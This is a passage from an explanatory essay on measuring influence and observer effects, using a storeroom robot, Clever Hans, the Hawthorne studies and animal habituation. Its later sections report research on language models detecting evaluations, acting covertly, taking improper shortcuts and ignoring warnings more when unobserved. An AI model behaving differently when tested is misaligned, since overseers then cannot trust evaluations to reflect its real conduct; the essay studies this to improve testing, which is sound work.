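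Some of the failures don't apply here, because the agents moved the sushi and put back the vase to reduce a penalty, and the manager isn't penalising anyone. Delayed effects are still a problem, since a worker's instruction may change what the robot does an hour later. It is also harder to define doing nothing for a person than for a simulated agent with a "nothing" action. Lindner and colleagues note that even an agent's presence can have an influence, so an inactive agent is not the same as an absent one.

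They also warn that in some surroundings any small action leads to a very different state. If the worker makes the robot swerve by a few centimetres, by the afternoon it may be in a different aisle than it would otherwise have been. The manager should therefore compare something coarser than the robot's exact position, such as how many crates it delivers, though even that may be sensitive to small changes.

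### When the robot is still learning

To measure how much people influence the robot's learning, the manager needs to know how the robot's policy would have developed without them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied a similar problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender system chooses which videos or posts to show people, and can change what they like. But people's preferences would also change without the system, so not every change is due to its influence.

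Ideally, the researchers would compare a user's preferences with those of someone who could access and take in all the available content. No such person exists, so they used a recommender that picks items at random and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They acknowledge that this corresponds to choosing a baseline in research on side effects.

They then simulated 1,000 users and added up how well each user's choices suited that user's preferences. The scores depend on which preferences they used.

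| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead looks best in the first column because it had moved users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy, as the other two columns show. But the researchers designed the simulation so that a recommender would gain by shifting preferences, so these figures don't measure how often real systems do it.

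A random recommender also influences people, even though its choices don't depend on them. Someone who sees random videos for a month may develop tastes she would never have acquired without a recommender. The manager could set up a similar baseline for his robot by having people walk about the storeroom according to a random script. Comparing this with ordinary storerooms would show what the robots learn from people who respond to them, but not what they learn from having people around at all.

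Carroll and colleagues' prediction method may be more useful to the manager. They trained a network on records of users interacting with several recommenders, then used it to simulate how users' preferences would develop under a different one. The manager could train a similar model on the histories of many robots to predict how a robot would develop without meeting anyone. This would be cheaper than keeping a second group of robots away from people. But if every robot in the records had worked among people, he would have little reason to trust the prediction.

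In a later paper, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, say that anyone who claims that an AI system influenced a person must answer the question "relative to what?" Their answer is an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. A policy π has an influence if

P(course of preferences | π) ≠ P(course of preferences | inaction)

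where a course of preferences is the whole sequence that a person goes through. The definition compares probabilities, so a difference between two individuals isn't enough to show influence, any more than a difference between two robots would be. The definition also gives only a yes or a no. To say how much influence there was, he still has to choose a measure, such as the difference in average speed.

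The natural baseline worked less well when Carroll and colleagues asked which influence an AI system should have. They compared eight aims, and each either encouraged undesirable influence or was too cautious. One aim was to please people while leaving their preferences to develop exactly as they would have naturally. In most of the examples, the system could achieve this only by doing nothing. Another aim allowed influence if the result was at least as good as inaction, judged by every set of preferences the person might come to have, but this too sometimes ruled out everything except inaction.

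They also point out that natural development isn't always good, and that people may want a system such as a teaching assistant because it changes them. The manager may likewise want people to change his robot. If it had never met anyone, it might have taken blind corners at full speed. He can use that behaviour as a baseline for measuring how much people have changed the robot, even if he doesn't want it to drive that way.

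## Does testing a robot change the behaviour being tested?

All the methods described so far require somebody to watch the robot, and most require somebody to arrange what it encounters. Either could influence the robot, so another baseline for the storeroom manager to consider is how the robot behaves when nobody is testing it.

Testing a robot can change its behaviour in three ways. The tester may give unintended cues, for example by standing closer to the crates he expects the robot to move. The robot may detect the test, perhaps because test crates always arrive one at a time, and behave differently than it does at work. Or the robot may learn from the test, so that by the fiftieth crate its policy is no longer the one the tester set out to study. The manager needs to know which of these is happening, because hiding behind a screen would stop the cues but not the learning.

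### A horse that watched its questioner

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping a hoof, as his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him to do. Hans seemed able to read, add and name the day of the week for any date. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst describes how he found out what the horse was doing.

Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. He held up number cards, sometimes so that only the horse, Hans, could see them. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when they repeated the sums with the answers known.

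Hans was evidently getting the answers from the questioner. To find out how, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he couldn't. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort does not explain the failures. In 39 of 108 earlier trials with smaller blinders, nobody could say whether Hans had seen the questioner, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans had not seen the questioner, which made it look as if the horse didn't need to see anyone.

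The cue was a tiny movement. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up a little without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 and stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans answered 14.

Pfungst had also found a category that the horse really used, upward movement. Hans stopped for a raised head, a raised arm or even a raised placard, but ignored sideways movements and a hand reaching into a pocket full of carrots. He had learned this distinction without anyone intending to teach it.

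Von Osten's experiments show how a tester's expectations can influence results that then seem to confirm them. He believed that Hans could hear questions he put silently. When he did something he thought would block the sound, Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong. When he left a way for the sound to get through, Hans got all 28 right. Pfungst repeated these tests and found that Hans could answer correctly even when he was supposedly unable to hear. Von Osten had apparently moved differently depending on which result he expected.

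A robot with a camera could pick up similar cues from the manager. Somebody who doesn't know what result he expects should therefore set out the crates in random order and leave before the robot arrives. But a machine can also give cues. If a conveyor pauses longer before it delivers a heavy crate, the robot may respond to the pause.

### What remains of the Hawthorne effect

The "Hawthorne effect" is the idea that people work differently because somebody is studying them. The name comes from experiments in the 1920s at the Hawthorne plant, an American factory where researchers varied the lighting. According to the usual story, output rose after every change, even when the room became dimmer.

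Levitt and List found and analysed the data from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, which people thought had been destroyed, for *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011). They call the remarkable patterns in earlier descriptions "entirely fictional". The Wilson Quarterly (2011) describes one likely source of the mistake. The Hawthorne researchers changed the lights on Sundays, when the factory was closed, and measured output on Mondays, but the workers produced more on Mondays than on other days anyway.

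Some weaker evidence of an effect remains. *The Hawthorne Effect Revisited* (Organizations and Markets, 2009) quotes an earlier version of the paper, which reported that output tended to be higher during the experiments and responded more to the experimenters' changes in lighting than to natural ones. Being studied may therefore have affected the workers somewhat, but far less than the story suggests.

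The manager could make the Monday mistake too. If he always tests his robot first thing in the morning, with a full battery and an empty storeroom, those conditions, rather than the test, may make it work faster than usual.

### Getting animals used to observers

Wild animals may flee from or threaten anyone who comes close enough to watch them. Ethologists, who study animals' natural behaviour, usually deal with this by habituation: they visit the same animals until the animals treat them as a neutral part of their surroundings. *Risk perception and terrestriality in primates* reports that this takes at least two to five years for great apes and between five months and two years for baboons. Few studies measure how long particular effects of an observer's presence take to disappear. *The Habituation Process in Two Groups of Wild Moor Macaques (Macaca maura)*, a more systematic study, covers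 more than 7,872 encounters over seven months. The macaques came to show fear less often and let people come closer.

An animal that no longer runs away may still react to its observer. *Habituation is not neutral or equal* cites a study of bat-eared foxes that were more vigilant early in each observation. *Intolerant baboons avoid observer proximity, creating biased inter-individual association patterns* found that baboons in the same group can differ in how well they tolerate people. A researcher who walks with the group will see the tolerant baboons together more often than the shy ones, and could wrongly conclude that the tolerant ones are friends.

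Hidden observation avoids some of these problems. Some reef fish pick parasites off other fish. Researchers recorded significantly more of these cleaning interactions when they filmed with no diver present than when divers watched directly.

The manager can easily observe a robot unseen by putting a camera in the ceiling. Habituation is riskier because it works by changing whatever is being observed. If he stands in the aisle every day until the robot ignores him, he has added to the influence people have had on its development, and he may have removed the response to people that he wanted to measure.

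### Can a system tell that it is in a test?

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it then acts differently. Much of the recent evidence comes from language models. In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 records from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which records came from tests. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for records in which a model carried out tasks.

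*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which summarises that study, repeated the exercise with newer material. It tested 12 models on 746 records, and their scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best.

These scores measure what models can do when asked outright. They don't show that a model would consider whether it is being tested while it works. Some of the clues may also have little to do with testing. About 11% of the variation in the ratings of real records depended on which model produced them, apparently because of the model's style. The researchers devised a correction for this, but the range of scores above doesn't include it.

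How a model recognises a test seems to depend on its size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, found that smaller models relied on the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reasoned about the situation.

A model's activations may also distinguish tests from real use when its answers don't mention testing. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used linear probes on the activations of six models. At the best layer for each model, the probe separated test questions from real users' messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that the model took the question for a test. The probe's score for a particular question also poorly predicted whether the model would mention testing. So even if a robot can describe its reasoning, the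 manager can't rely on that description to find out whether the robot has noticed a test.

Training can increase this awareness even when nobody intends it to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% during training. OpenAI found that its o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they would be graded or overseen as training to improve their abilities continued. In Heidari and colleagues' study, the distinction was already present after the models' initial training on text, became clearer when they learned from examples of good answers, and then stayed about the same.

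### Recognising a test and acting differently

A system may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tried to separate recognition from its effects. They tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings encountered during long tasks, then looked at comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

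Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Its belief about what the test measured mattered much more. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. Telling the models the right or wrong aim also shifted their success substantially, in opposite directions. However, the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models from one company are a small sample.

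Other models do respond to simply being told that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took an improper shortcut in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the experiment very tentative.

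Being told about monitoring can also change a model's choices. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that somebody might monitor their answers, by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

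The strongest evidence that awareness of being tested can change behaviour comes from experiments that altered that awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published work on training models not to act covertly. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about their situation, and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being evaluated. Some of the improvement may therefore have depended on the models recognising the tests.

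The latest system cards, which are companies' reports on their own models, contain more about whether models recognise tests than about how this changes their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a reviewer with access to the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that the card gives little information about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

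All of these results concern language models, and a physical robot would have different clues, such as an unusually tidy floor or a person holding a clipboard. But a robot doesn't need the concept of a test to behave differently in one. It only needs to respond to something that tests have in common. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore avoid the question of whether a system is "aware" and measure the difference in behaviour directly:

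ED = P(behaviour in tests) − P(behaviour in ordinary use)

They call this the evaluation differential, and prove that nobody can calculate it from an overall average. Suppose one robot leaves in place half the red crates in the test bay and half of those that arrive with the deliveries. Another leaves in place every red crate in the test bay and none of those that arrive with the deliveries. If the manager takes half his observations from each place, both robots score 50%, and more observations won't distinguish them unless he records the results for each place separately.

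A difference between a robot's behaviour in tests and at work can reverse a conclusion about safety. If a robot blocks the fire door in 5% of tests, it may seem to meet a limit of 10%. But if it does so 20 percentage points more often at work, it blocks the door 25% of the time there and exceeds the limit.

### When the test is the lesson

Most of the language models in these studies did not learn from the test questions, because developers normally fix a model's parameters before testing it. A robot that keeps learning while it works will also learn from its tests unless somebody prevents this.

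Suppose the robot has only ever handled matt crates and grips every crate equally hard. The manager wants to know whether it treats glossy crates differently, so he mixes 60 of them in with the usual ones. Each glossy crate slips a little, and each slip closes 5% of the remaining gap between the robot's old grip and the firmer grip that glossy crates need. After n glossy crates, the robot has closed

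1 − 0.95ⁿ

of the gap. That is nothing before the first crate, 40% after ten and 95% after 60. The average over all 60 tests is 68%, so the manager will report that his robot distinguishes glossy crates from matt ones. He will be right about the robot he has now, but his tests created the category.

Tests can also remove a category. If the robot avoids warm crates because one damaged its gripper, testing it with thirty harmless warm crates may teach it to stop avoiding them.

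Only the robot's response to the first glossy crate is unaffected by earlier ones. A single response is very little evidence if the robot's behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. Transfer tests on animals have the same weakness, because an item is new to an animal only once.

A robot can also learn to detect a test. Rewarding every answer, as in the pigeon experiment with coloured circles, avoids teaching the robot which answer is right. But a robot that gets a reward whatever it does in the test bay could learn that its choices there don't matter. It would then have a reason to treat the bay differently from the rest of the storeroom.

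### Freezing, copying and watching from a distance

The most direct way to stop a robot learning from a test is to freeze it by switching off whatever changes its network. The manager can copy the network first, test the frozen copy and leave the original at work. He should also reset the copy's memory between tests, because a network with a memory can adapt to recent events even if its connections are fixed.

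Copying also solves the problem of the first response, because 60 copies that each meet one glossy crate give 60 first responses. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) recommends a similar approach for language models, in which researchers run a fixed set of test situations repeatedly, because behaviour varies, and do so again after every update. Each month, the manager could give the same set to a new copy of his robot to see how the robot is changing.

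But a frozen copy can still respond to cues and detect that it is being tested. It can see the manager lean forward, and if the original has already learned to recognise the test bay, the copy will recognise it too.

If he can't switch off learning, he can test several copies in different orders. One copy might meet glossy crates first, and another might meet warm ones first. If the second copy distinguishes warm crates but the first no longer does, the tests with glossy crates have probably changed how that copy treats warmth. Averaging over many orders spreads such effects more evenly but doesn't remove them, because every copy still learns something from being tested.

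A simulator makes copies and resets easy, and no tester has to be in view, but the robot may easily recognise that it is in a simulation. According to Infobae, OpenAI reports that its models can notice inconsistencies even in simulations based on real conversations, and that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. A robot trained on real camera images might also respond to rendered ones as unfamiliar without knowing that they are part of a test.

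Records of the robot's ordinary work avoid all three problems, provided that keeping them doesn't affect the robot. But they can't show how the robot treats a cold red crate if the storeroom never receives one, which is why tests were needed in the first place.

The manager can combine the two by using ordinary records to check his tests. He looks for situations at work that resemble the test situations and checks whether the robot does the same thing in both. Finding good matches is difficult, as Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge. It may be easier to build the tests from events that happened at work. OpenAI built tests from its models' past failures, and improving the models' performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

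### Two copies, one tested

The manager can measure how much his 60 tests change the robot by copying it into two bodies of the same model. Copy A takes the tests in the test bay. Copy B does its ordinary work for the same length of time, moving the same number of crates, all of them matt. He doesn't have to test either copy beforehand, because they start out identical, and a preliminary test might teach them something.

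He then switches off learning in both copies. He presents 50 glossy crates to each copy in the test bay, mixes 50 more into its usual deliveries, and counts how often it leaves a glossy crate in place. The results here are invented.

| | Glossy crates left in the test bay | Glossy crates left among the usual deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A (tested) | 34 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Copy B (not tested) | 12 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

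In the test bay, copy A leaves 68% of the glossy crates and copy B leaves 24%. The earlier tests therefore seem to have raised the rate by 44 percentage points. The margin of error is about 18 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Among the usual deliveries, the difference is 18 points, barely more than the margin of error. With 200 crates for each copy, the margin would shrink to about 9 points, and the manager could be more confident that the tests had affected the robot's ordinary work.

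The table also shows that copy A behaves differently in tests. Its rates in the two places differ by 28 points, while copy B's differ by only 2. Much of what copy A learned seems to affect it only in the test bay. If the manager had tested only copy A, and only in the bay, he would have greatly overestimated how much gloss affects the robot at work.

Whoever sets out the crates should not know which copy is which, or the manager may repeat von Osten's mistake. The manager should also swap the two networks between the bodies halfway through the final count, in case one gripper is more worn than the other. He needs several pairs of copies, because the margins of error above don't include chance differences in learning.

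### What a frozen copy cannot show

A frozen copy preserves the robot's policy at the moment of copying, but the original keeps working, and a month later it may have lost some categories and formed others. The manager could keep making new copies, but each would be out of date as soon as the original learned something that mattered.

A frozen copy also cannot show how the robot will respond to new lessons, such as how quickly it would learn to avoid one maker's crates if they started to break. To find out, the manager has to let a copy learn. He could give it a few breakable crates from that maker, see which other crates it then avoids, and discard the copy, leaving the original unaffected.

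Freezing may also switch off part of the robot's normal behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives a similar warning about models that reason before they answer. A model can pass a test with its reasoning switched on even though training has changed it in ways that appear when the reasoning is off, so the result applies only to the configuration tested. A robot that normally tightens its grip after every slip may lose that ability when frozen. A frozen copy might then keep dropping a wet crate that the original would hold after one or two drops.
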